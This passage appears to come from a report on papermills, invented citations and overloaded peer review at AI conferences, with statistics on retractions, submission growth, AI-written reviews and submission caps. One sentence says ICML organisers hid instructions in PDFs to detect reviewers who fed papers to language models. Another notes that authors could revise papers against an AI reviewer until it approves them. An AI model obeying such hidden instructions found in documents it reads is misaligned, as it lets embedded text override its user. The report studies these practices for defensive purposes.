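IEEE retracts more papers, with less explanation. Because 9,526 of its notices give little or no information about the cause, nobody can work out from them how many of the papers came from mills. Its median delay of 41 days also understates how long retraction takes, because a delay can only be measured for a paper that has already been retracted. The median leaves out the 1,417 papers described earlier, which IEEE had published over about six years, because Oppenlaender collected the data in February 2026, before they were retracted.

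Retraction totals can also jump when a publisher finds a group of people who were letting bad papers through. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* whose records looked abnormal. These editors made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but they handled 30.2% of the articles it retracted. More than half of them had also written papers that the journal retracted. Finding such a group can add hundreds of retractions in one year, even if the number of new fake papers is falling.

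### Invented references at AI conferences

Invented references are easier to count than fake experiments, because a cited work either exists or does not. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and their workshops. Software extracted about 740,000 references, selected those that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, and flagged 4,104 that it could not match to a known paper. The researchers then checked these by hand. They ignored references to works published elsewhere, so the reported rates are lower bounds.

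The figure for NeurIPS 2025 comes from GPTZero, which sells detection software. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) compares the 53 affected papers with the 5,290 that the conference accepted. The biomedical figures come from a study in *The Lancet* led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. Retraction Watch summarises the study in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

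| Papers | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 2.59% |
| EMNLP 2025 alone | 3.70% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | At least 1% |
| Biomedical papers, 2023 | 0.04% |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.22% |
| Biomedical papers, first seven weeks of 2026 | 0.36% |

AI conferences therefore seem to be much worse affected than biomedicine, perhaps because their authors started using AI tools earlier. The problem is no longer limited to workshops, since 3.3% of main-conference papers at EMNLP 2025 had an invented reference. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* found problems in a similar share of papers, between 2% and 6%, at four other computing conferences in 2025, although this includes references that only had a reworded title. Some of those proceedings had fewer than 50 papers, so one or two papers could change the percentage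 a lot. *GhostCite* (2026) gives a lower rate of 0.86% for 56,381 conference papers, but that is an average over six years, most of them before the recent increase.

The chairs of ACL 2026 found over 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent works. They checked every flagged reference by hand before rejecting the papers. ACL (2026) states that the authors must resubmit in the normal way.

Most references that look suspicious are only careless mistakes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and could confirm that 30 were invented. Sakai and colleagues found that 5% of papers with one reference flagged by their software contained an invented reference, compared with 77% of papers with four or more flagged.

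### How far apart the estimates are

The largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in four archives. Its baseline is the share of references from before language models became common that it could not match to any known work. It treats any later excess over that baseline as invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv. The study estimates that the four archives together gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

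Zhao's team and Topaz's team reached very different totals for invented references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone. Topaz's team found 4,046 in just over three years, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. Topaz's team counted individual references that its system judged to be fabricated, so it would miss fabricated references that the system was unsure about. Zhao's method would also count references that had become harder to match for other reasons. Both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024, so the increase is well established, but the true level is uncertain by well over a factor of ten. Ranking conferences or fields using figures from different studies would be unwise.

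Invented references are also a poor measure of papermill activity. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. If mills were the main source, one might expect the invented references to be concentrated in a small number of papers. Most of the researchers involved probably did real work and failed to check what an AI tool gave them.

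### Damage that researchers have measured

Invented references usually get through moderation and peer review, and they are rarely corrected after publication. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the references they judged to be invented remained after peer review. Moderators at arXiv reject many papers that contain invented references, usually for other reasons, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still get through. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

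Once several papers have cited an invented work, it can get its own entry in Google Scholar. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. A careful author who searches for the title may find the entry and conclude that the work exists. Sakai and colleagues argue against automatically punishing authors who cite invented works, since an author may have copied the reference from a source they had good reason to trust.

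Invented references often credit people with work that is not theirs. Naddaf and Quill describe in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* how Guillaume Cabanac, who runs the Problematic Paper Screener, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited a work under his name that he did not recognise. Real researchers named in invented references have on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references.

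Some journals put well-known researchers' names on papers they did not write. According to 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026) ("A nasty scam: junk AI papers add famous authors"), Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, received an alert about a new paper under his name that he had not written. After he complained, the journal replaced his name with somebody else's, and two days later with a third person's. A sister journal has published dozens of papers under the names of famous AI researchers. Such papers can appear on researchers' automatically generated profiles, which is another reason for hiring committees not to rely on those profiles.

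Unreliable papers also influence work outside their own field. Lou and colleagues report that patents and clinical trials have cited problematic papers on non-coding RNA, and that reviews of medical evidence have included retracted studies. Oppenlaender adds policy documents to the list. These examples show that the damage can reach patients, but not how often unreliable papers changed anyone's decisions.

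### What AI writing tools did to output and quality

Zhao and colleagues also compared senior authors whose papers contained invented references with authors who published in the same field at the same time. On arXiv, those with invented references had published 62% fewer papers than the comparison group before 2023. By 2025, their output had nearly doubled relative to that group's, closing most of the gap.

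This fits other research, cited by Zhao's team, which found that scientists who use AI publish more. The finding is weaker evidence that the tools caused the increase in this group, because somebody who posts ten papers in a year has ten chances to include an invented reference. A search for such references will therefore tend to pick out people who have recently published a lot.

The effect on quality is harder to measure than the effect on output. The research led by Mathijs De Vaan, described earlier, suggests that polished prose is no longer a sign of good work when a language model helped to write it. Weak papers therefore take longer to identify, but the research doesn't show that the average paper has become worse.

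### How bad studies could distort a review

A few invented results can change the conclusion of a review that combines several studies, even though such a review is supposed to be more reliable than any one of them. Suppose a review covers ten studies of how much a coding assistant speeds up programmers. Eight genuine studies report an average gain of 5%, and two invented ones report 30%. The average of all ten is (8 × 5 + 2 × 30) / 10 = 10%, twice the average of the genuine studies.

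In practice the distortion could be worse, because reviews usually give more weight to larger studies, and inventing a larger study takes no extra work. If each invented study reports enough programmers to get three times the weight of an honest one, the average rises to (8 × 5 + 6 × 30) / 14, or about 16%.

Retraction often comes too late to prevent this. Hindawi papers were retracted after a median delay of 480 days, so a reviewer could easily have included one in good faith before its retraction. Somebody would then have to notice the retraction and redo the calculation. Formulaic papers can cause a similar problem without fraud. If researchers publish only the associations that reach significance, a review of the published papers will overstate the effect.

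Computing researchers write fewer reviews of this kind than medical researchers do. Their surveys more often list the scores reported for different methods, so the more likely harm is that later authors copy a false score from one table to the next.

### Wasted time and lost attention

Readers probably lose little time to invented references. If one person spent ten minutes looking for each of the 146,932 in Zhao's estimate, the total would be about 24,500 hours, or 14 working years. Formulaic papers may well waste more time, because readers have to read part of each one to discover that it adds nothing. If 10,000 such papers each took 15 minutes from 30 people, the loss would be 75,000 hours, or 43 working years. Even that is small when spread across all researchers. Reviewers lose more time per paper, because they cannot stop after the abstract.

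A more serious possibility is that too many papers make it harder for good new ideas to get noticed. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers a year, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and its list of most-cited papers changed less. New papers were also less likely to become highly cited or to displace earlier work.

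Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too much to read make sense of a new paper by relating it to work they already know, which encourages authors to present their papers as small additions to that work. New ideas also arrive so quickly that each distracts people from the others before any becomes established.

A larger literature also makes it less likely that two colleagues have read the same paper, and this effect can be stronger than one might expect. Suppose each researcher reads 100 papers a year, picked at random. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the chance that two particular colleagues have both read a given paper, and could discuss it, is 10% × 10% = 1%. In a field ten times the size, it is 1% × 1% = 0.01%, a hundred times lower. Real researchers don't pick at random, and they rely on recommendations partly to avoid this problem, but recommendations tend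 to favour people who are already well known.

There are good reasons to be careful about blaming papermills for this. Chu and Evans counted all papers, so a large number of excellent papers might have the same effect as a large number of weak ones. Large fields may also differ from small ones in other ways, for example by being older or having fewer easy discoveries left. Machine learning is at least a partial exception, since it grew enormously and still adopted the transformer, now the usual design for language models, within a few years of its publication in 2017. Weak papers plausibly add to the problem, but nobody has measured how much.

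### Do weak papers go unread?

Some people think weak papers do little harm because hardly anyone reads them, and this is partly right. Specialists know which conferences and research groups to follow, and a reader who follows only those may never come across a papermill paper. The concentration of citations that Chu and Evans describe also suggests that most new papers in a large field get little attention.

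The heavily cited animal-themed algorithms and the papers on vitamin D and depression, both described earlier, are exceptions. But critics chose the algorithms because they were famous, and the vitamin D example covers only four papers, so we can't infer much about a typical weak paper from either.

Citations are an imperfect measure of how much a paper is read. Mills sell them, and authors sometimes copy references from other papers, so a paper can have plenty of citations and few readers. A better test would be to take a random sample of formulaic papers and read the sentences that cite them. The papers have probably done little damage if most of those sentences just list them among many others, but the damage could be considerable if later authors use their numbers.

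Even a paper that nobody reads after publication has taken up its reviewers' time. Whether or not anybody believes its results, it may also help its author get a job that would otherwise have gone to a more careful researcher.

AI systems weaken the argument further, because they can go through far more papers than a person would, including ones no specialist would open. Richardson and colleagues warn that these systems cannot yet distinguish good science from poor or fraudulent science. However, Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with some invented references, even the genuine references favoured productive and highly cited authors. If AI tools chose many of those references, as seems likely, they may mostly ignore weak papers by little-known researchers, but they would also tend to ignore good ones.

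## Reviewing when submissions outgrow the supply of reviewers

AI conferences now receive so many papers that they struggle to find enough experienced reviewers, and a weak paper takes about as long to review as a good one. Reviewing was already unreliable when these conferences were much smaller. Unreliable reviewing gives authors a good reason to keep resubmitting weak papers, which adds to the load.

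### How fast submissions are growing

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | About half as many in 2025 | Nearly 29,000 in 2026 |
| ICML | 6,538 in 2023 | 24,661 in 2026 |
| NeurIPS | 21,575 in 2025 | Around 40,000 in 2026 |
| ICLR | 19,525 in 2026 | Around 60,000 for 2027 |

The AAAI figures come from *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The ICML figures come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study run with the conference's organisers. The official earlier totals for NeurIPS and ICLR come from *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) and ICLR (2026), respectively.

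The latest figures for NeurIPS and ICLR are unofficial and probably overstate how many papers needed review. Raffel put NeurIPS at around 40,000 in June, but *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives 30,709. Hiemstra (2026) reported the 60,000 for ICLR in a social media post. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that only 40,458 of those papers had public ratings by 6 November, and that about 2,200 more had been withdrawn or desk-rejected. Authors usually register a title and abstract before the full paper is due, so many of the missing papers may never have been finished. Even so, the number of reviewed papers at ICLR more than doubled in a year.

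Conferences have found more reviewers, but often less experienced ones. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. The NeurIPS chairs say that in 2025 they had to choose more area chairs from people who had nominated themselves, many of them new to the job. Papers submitted to ICLR had about four reviews each for the 2026 conference and about three for 2027. Even so, the first round of reviews for 2027 took 188 working years, assuming three hours per review.

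### More researchers, or more papers from each?

The growth in papers up to 2025 came mainly from new authors, since the average author's fractional output fell slightly in the arXiv figures described earlier. But people who posted papers in both 2021 and 2025 raised their fractional output by about 40%.

Very prolific authors account for few conference papers. Fewer than 0.2% of authors were listed on more than 20 submissions to ICLR 2026, and ICML received 24,661 submissions, about one for every three authors.

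Papers from people who can't yet review are a bigger problem, because each adds work without adding a reviewer. When explaining its rules for 2027, ICLR said that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. About 40% of those had authors who submitted several such papers. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the group and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. It described many of these papers as excellent, so having no author on the committee is a poor reason to reject a paper.

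The most recent jump in submissions is harder to explain. The number of machine-learning researchers can hardly have doubled in a year, so people are probably submitting more papers each. AI tools are the most obvious possible cause, but nobody has yet separated their effect from that of other causes.

### What a reviewer can find in a few hours

ICML's main-track reviewers wrote about five reviews each in 2026, or roughly two days of unpaid work at three hours a review. In three hours, a competent reviewer can read the main text, identify its claims, search for papers from the same template, check a few references and notice a missing baseline. They can't normally rerun a long experiment or check the code for data leakage, and they have no way to find out who did the work. ICML doesn't require them to read the appendices, where authors often put the details of tuning and seeds.

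Reviewers also miss errors in the papers they read. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that had been inserted into a paper. This is a single test, but it is a reason not to treat acceptance as a check for mistakes.

Reviewers are better at recognising poor work than at ranking good work. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) followed the papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014 for seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no relation to later citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with lower scores tended to get fewer citations. This may be partly because they appeared in less visible venues. Still, it suggests that a reviewer's few hours are better spent filtering out weak papers than ranking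 good ones.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees to measure how far decisions depend on who reviews a paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
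| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | About half |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but if NeurIPS had rerun either year's reviewing, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The committees agreed even less about the best work. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but they both picked only three of the same papers.

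Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When the organisers asked the area chairs and their seniors about the split decisions, they answered 48% of the time that the paper could have gone either way. Some authors also put more effort into answering whichever committee had given them better scores, which may have increased the disagreement a little.

Reviewing is so noisy that a rejected paper, resubmitted unchanged, has on average about a one in seven chance of being accepted by a new committee. Resubmission also makes acceptance a weaker sign of quality. In the earlier example, a careful paper had a 60% chance of acceptance. If a weak one has a 5% chance, the careful paper is 12 times as likely to get in at the first attempt. After up to three attempts, the chances are 94% and 14%, so the careful paper is less than seven times as likely to get in. Good papers need resubmission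 too, so this is no reason to condemn it. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues.

Decisions did not become noticeably less consistent between the two experiments, although submissions grew more than fivefold. However, using a statistical model of ICLR's first-round ratings, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. In their simulations, the chance of rejection for a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% to 25% over the same period.

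Up to 2025, disagreement between reviewers of the same paper changed little, but the papers themselves seemed more alike, and fewer got clearly high ratings. This could be because a growing share were competent but unremarkable, as many formulaic papers are, although reviewers may just have become more reluctant to give high scores. In the model, the sharp drop in 2027 instead comes mostly from ICLR collecting fewer reviews per paper and using a rating scale with only four levels.

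These simulations use only first-round scores, and final scores up to 2025 show no such trend. Reviewers may learn from the authors' replies, or may just move towards one another's scores. The NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores to end an argument with the authors but stayed silent or critical in private.

Extra reviews would not help much. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that going back to the 2026 number of reviews per paper would require roughly another 50 working years of reviewer time at ICLR, and would raise the share of accepted papers that deserved their places only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

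### What 10,000 weak papers cost

Suppose authors write 10,000 weak papers, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, and send each one to up to three conferences. The 5% is a reasonable guess because papers from the bottom half get in at the same rate in *Change the Funnel*'s model, which is based on the NeurIPS experiments.

| Round | Submissions | Reviews, at four each | Acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
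| First | 10,000 | 40,000 | 500 |
| Second | 9,500 | 38,000 | 475 |
| Third | 9,025 | 36,100 | 451 |
| Total | 28,525 | 114,100 | About 1,426 |

That is about one and a half times the 76,139 reviews ICLR 2026 collected for all its papers, and at three hours per review it would take 171 working years. Each acceptance requires 80 reviews, compared with fewer than seven for a paper with a 60% chance of acceptance.

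Stricter reviewing would not reduce this load. If the chance of acceptance fell to 2.5%, only about 730 of the papers would be accepted, but more would be resubmitted, and the number of reviews would rise slightly to about 117,000. To save reviewers' time, a conference has to stop weak papers before full review or discourage people from submitting them.

### AI-written papers and reviews at one workshop

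Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Submissions to the field's main workshop rose over its three meetings from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, with only seven months between the last two. These figures come from *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by the workshop's chairs.

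| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 801 |
| Papers with one author | 9% | 24% |
| Papers whose first author had another first-author submission | 6% | 19% |
| Reviews flagged throughout as AI-written | Almost none | 17% |

Single-author papers account for more than a quarter of the growth. One person was the first author of six submissions. The chairs, though experts in the subject, often read an abstract three times and still didn't know what it was claiming.

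Arditi and colleagues ran every paper and review through Pangram, the detector that the NeurIPS position-paper chairs used, and measured what share of each one's passages it flagged as AI-written. Over 90% of spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged. The share rose with each lower tier and was highest in papers that reviewers or chairs rejected. It was also above average in single-author papers and in papers by people with several first-author submissions.

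By 2026, half of the reviews had at least one flagged passage. Heavily AI-written papers got an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. For a fairer comparison, the chairs looked at the 24 heavily AI-written papers that had at least one review of each kind. For these papers, the recommendations in AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average, and all four of the more specific ratings were also higher.

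If that difference is typical, AI-written reviews help AI-written papers get accepted. But 24 papers is a small sample, and nobody assigned the reviewers at random. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Reviewers who have AI write their reviews might have skimmed the paper and scored it generously anyway. The comparison also doesn't show which score was right.

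As with the NeurIPS position papers, a high Pangram score is evidence about the prose, not the research, and reviewers may mark such papers down only because they dislike the style. The result for desk-rejected papers is partly circular, since the chairs ran Pangram on the abstracts to choose which papers to consider for rejection. The growth in submissions may also be partly due to the field's popularity. The analysis is good evidence that more of the text at this workshop is AI-written and that papers with such text did worse in review, but it doesn't show how many of those papers were papermill-style.

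### Quick triage by area chairs

Reviewers seem better at spotting poor papers than at ranking good ones, so a quick first look by area chairs could save reviewers a lot of work. ICML 2026 had 1,728 area chairs, or about one for every 14 papers. At ten minutes per paper, each area chair would need a little over two hours.

Triage is risky because one person's first impression is unreliable. Arbuzov and colleagues used the 2014 experiment to estimate how noisy a single review is, which also gives a rough idea of how triage would work. The results below assume that an area chair's quick look is as accurate as a full review, which is optimistic, that the chair rejects the worst-looking fifth of papers, and that quality and errors both follow bell curves.

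| Who has to reject the paper | Bottom-half papers stopped | Top-quarter papers wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One area chair | 32% | 4% |
| Two area chairs, independently | 12% | 0.2% |

At a conference with 40,000 papers, a single chair who wrongly stops 4% of the top quarter would reject 400 good papers. Requiring two people to agree would reduce this to 0.2%, or 20 papers, which seems well worth the extra ten minutes, although it lets more weak papers through. In the earlier example, a single chair who stopped a third of the weak papers in each round would cut the number of reviews from 114,100 to about 77,000.

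Authors whose papers fail triage would get little or no feedback, which is hardest on newcomers. A hurried reader may also be swayed by polished writing, which anyone can now produce with AI. Both problems are less serious if the area chair has to give a specific reason for rejecting a paper, such as naming three others from the same template.

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a more elaborate version. An AI check first turns back badly written or unsound papers. Submitters then rank short summaries of one another's papers, with 20 people judging each paper, and only the top 30% get three full reviews. In their simulation, papers ranking between the top 3% and the top 10% have a 95.5% chance of acceptance, compared with 74% now, and reviewing takes a little over half as much time. The main weakness is the simulation's assumption that someone reading a summary judges a paper as accurately as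 a reviewer reading the whole thing. Astronomers who apply for time on the ALMA telescope already rank one another's short proposals, with reasonable results, but those proposals have no experiments to check.

Summaries might work particularly well for formulaic papers. Arbuzov and colleagues would assign the summaries at random, but someone who received ten on the same topic would see at once if six made the same claim about different datasets.

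### Checks before review

Some checks can be done without judging whether a paper is interesting. For its 2026 conference, ICLR used software to find references to works that do not exist. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging titles that authors had translated into English, so an area chair looked at each flagged paper before the programme chairs checked its references. At least three people saw each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. The workshop chairs also checked by hand every paper that their software flagged, and rejected only those with incomprehensible abstracts or egregious invented references. They removed 59 of the 801 submissions.

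Authors can easily verify the evidence, and human confirmation protects them from the software's mistakes. But confirmation takes time from the busiest people at the conference, and the check catches only carelessness. The leaf-disease paper would pass because all its references are real.

A search for near-duplicates would be more useful against formulaic papers. ICLR (2025) has already complained about authors who submit several very similar variants of one paper. Software could give reviewers a list of the five papers most similar to each submission, including papers by other people, rather than rejecting anything itself. Reviewers could then dismiss a misleading match in a few minutes, before it kept a paper from being published.

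### When reviewers use AI without being asked

Many reviewers already use AI, regardless of the rules. Pangram's makers classified 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). ICLR's organisers ran two detectors, told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written, and left the chairs to judge the quality of those reviews. This seems a sensible way to use imperfect detectors.

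ICML 2026 ran the best experiment so far. Some reviewers were banned from using AI. Others could use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge a paper or draft the review. The organisers randomly picked a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy, and assigned those papers only to reviewers who were banned from using AI.

| | Reviewers under the ban only | Limited AI use allowed |
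|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

A second comparison, between reviewers assigned at random to the two policies on the same 940 papers, also found practically no difference in scores.

This does not show that AI-written reviews are harmless, because the experiment compared two policies and many reviewers broke theirs. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the other policy admitted using it in a way that policy forbade. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the PDFs to catch reviewers who gave the files to a language model, but they detected AI use this way in only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban.

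The ban did change how people reviewed. In a sample of reviews, Pangram classified 59% as human-written for the papers moved to the ban and 37% for the others. If using AI raised a reviewer's score by a full point, this 22-percentage-point gap would have made the average scores differ by about 0.2, but they differed by only 0.01. So the kind of AI use that a ban prevents probably has little effect on scores. But reviewers who have AI write the whole review may well be the ones who ignore bans. The experiment provides little evidence about their scores, which could still be as generous as those in the AI-written reviews at the workshop.

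Allowing reviewers limited use of AI can be defended because it did no visible harm and a ban is hard to enforce. A reason to ban it is that authors may want a human judgement, and 29% of papers at ICML came with a request for one. A compromise is to give reviewers AI advice about their own reviews. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of the reviewers who received such advice revised their reviews, which became longer and more informative.

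### AI as an official reviewer

AAAI went further for its 2026 conference, adding one AI review to the two or more human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day. In a survey, participants preferred them to the human reviews for technical accuracy and suggestions. About half of the committee members and chairs who replied thought the AI reviews had found problems that people would have missed. Respondents commonly complained that the AI reviews made too much of minor issues. About one in seven of the committee members and chairs said an AI review had changed their evaluation, while more than half said it had not.

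Using AI scores to decide what to accept is much riskier, because the scores depend heavily on which model is used. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave the same 150 papers to six AI reviewers. Four rated 80% to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or better, while the other two rated only 7% and 17% that highly. By comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4%. In Verma's own study, four of six OpenAI models accepted nearly all 137 papers.

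Models are better at ranking papers than at scoring them. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared accepted and rejected papers from ICLR 2026. Given one of each, GPT-6 Astra rated the accepted paper higher about 51% of the time, no better than chance. When it instead estimated each paper's percentile among the submissions, it placed the accepted paper higher 72% of the time. On 99 papers from ICLR 2027, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human. The samples are small, and agreeing with reviewers is a modest achievement when they agree so little with one another. But for ranking papers, a good model now seems at least as useful as one more human reviewer.

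AI scores also change from one run to the next. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a study by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, who had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers, and two others did so for only about a third. Scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for at least 91.5% of the papers, so Voss's view that the models failed at the most basic task seems too harsh. Pairs of human reviewers at ICLR give the same score only 33.9% of the time, according to *DeepInstructor* (2026), although that compares two different people instead of one person asked twice.

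Reviewers can be consistent without being accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. An AI reviewer that always gave the same paper the same answer would remove the advantage of resubmitting a weak paper unchanged. But if several conferences used the same model, all of them would reject a good paper that it misjudged, whereas with human reviewers the paper would at least get another chance.

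Authors can also test drafts on an AI reviewer and revise them in response, which the AppliedScientist system described earlier already automates. If a conference used a similar reviewer to make decisions, authors could keep revising a paper until it was approved, whether or not the research had improved. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports this sort of weakness in such tools. An AI reviewer that looks for errors is safer, because authors who revise against it will at least correct some mistakes.

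Raffel suggests, not entirely seriously, a separate journal where AI reviews every submission within minutes for a small fee. This would reduce the work for human reviewers, and acceptance could show that a paper meets basic standards. But people who need publications for a CV would have little reason to use the journal unless employers counted its papers, and if employers did, it would become a very efficient papermill.

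For now, the most defensible use of AI is to add a list of possible errors and similar papers to the human reviews, and leave the decision to people. NeurIPS is testing a related idea at its 2026 conference. Volunteer reviewers work without AI, with a chatbot, or with a chatbot that gives more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading.

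## Setting limits on submissions

Conferences and archives can't easily find more reviewers, so many have begun to limit submissions. The simplest limit is a *submission cap*, a maximum number of papers per person in a given period. Caps are easy to explain, but most affect few people, and those few can often avoid them with a co-author's help. Rules that make authors lose time or reputation for every weak paper look more promising, although nobody has yet tested one on its own.

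| Venue | Limit | Whose allowance a paper uses |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two submissions a month, and three active at once | Only the person who submits it |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers, at most one of them without a qualified reviewer among its authors | Every author's |
| STOC 2027 | Five papers | Every author's |
| CVPR 2026 | 25 papers | Every author's |
| VLDB | 12 papers a year, and two a month | Every author's |
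| TMLR | Two solo papers a year, or nine with nine authors each | Every author's, but less when there are more of them |

STOC is a leading conference on the theory of computing, and VLDB is a database conference. The limits for CVPR and VLDB come from *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026).

### arXiv's two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted only two submissions a month from each submitter, in every subject. The limit of three active submissions dates from 2024, according to 闻 (2026). In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the monthly limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. In September, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions to its main AI category had grown more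 than sixfold.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who send many low-quality papers. He says other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result (quoted in Gault, 2026). A limit per person suits that problem, but co-authors can get around it by taking turns to submit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, notes that arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate, and that this would work just as well for a papermill. At two papers each, a laboratory of 12 people could post 24 papers a month.

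Avasthi also worries about a student who wants to post several thesis chapters, and about a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work. A rejected paper uses up one of the two places, so authors may hold back unusual work. For most people these drawbacks amount to a few weeks' delay, because two papers a month is 24 a year, ten times the average for computer scientists on arXiv. Delay matters more just before a deadline. STOC requires authors to submit every paper to arXiv first, so somebody with five STOC papers has to post some of them early or ask co-authors to do it.

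Avasthi's best point is that if a small group causes the problem, arXiv should restrict that group. Moderators used to do this at their discretion, but each decision took up time that arXiv is trying to save. As a compromise, arXiv could automatically raise the limit for people whose recent papers moderators have accepted.

### ICLR's limits for everyone and for newcomers

ICLR 2027 caps submissions at 20 papers per person, though its chairs think even that is too many and find it hard to imagine how anybody could contribute meaningfully to so many. They set the cap high because junior researchers often can't control which papers the head of their laboratory joins, and a sudden lower limit could have blocked those researchers' own papers. The cap therefore affects almost nobody. ICLR reports that many of the few authors who submitted more than 20 papers the year before had acceptance rates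 well below average. None had more than 20 accepted, so each could have had the same papers accepted under the cap by choosing the right 20 to submit.

The newcomer rule affects more people. Newcomers are people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field. Under the rule, an author may appear on only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. The figures in the previous section imply that about 8% of ICLR 2026 submissions came from authors with several such papers. If those papers had come in pairs, the rule would have removed half of them, or about 4% of all submissions.

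Newcomers can avoid the rule by adding a qualified reviewer who did none of the work. The chairs admit that this gives reviewers a reason to sell or give away authorship, and ask people to report such offers. One willing reviewer could cover 20 papers, and the chairs set the general cap partly to prevent this on a larger scale. Four newcomers with four joint papers could also list only one of their names on each, which would be just as dishonest and harder to notice.

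The rule can also hurt established researchers from other fields, and junior researchers with several good papers that earlier reviewers treated badly. The chairs acknowledge both problems but believe that doing nothing would be worse for most authors.

### When a co-author is over the limit

Shah objects that plain caps can penalise students for how many papers their professor submits, citing a 2025 analysis of desk rejections by Cao and colleagues. Suppose a professor appears on 25 papers at a conference with a cap of 20, each with a different student as first author, so five papers must be dropped. Each student wrote one paper and broke no rule, but has a one in five chance of losing it.

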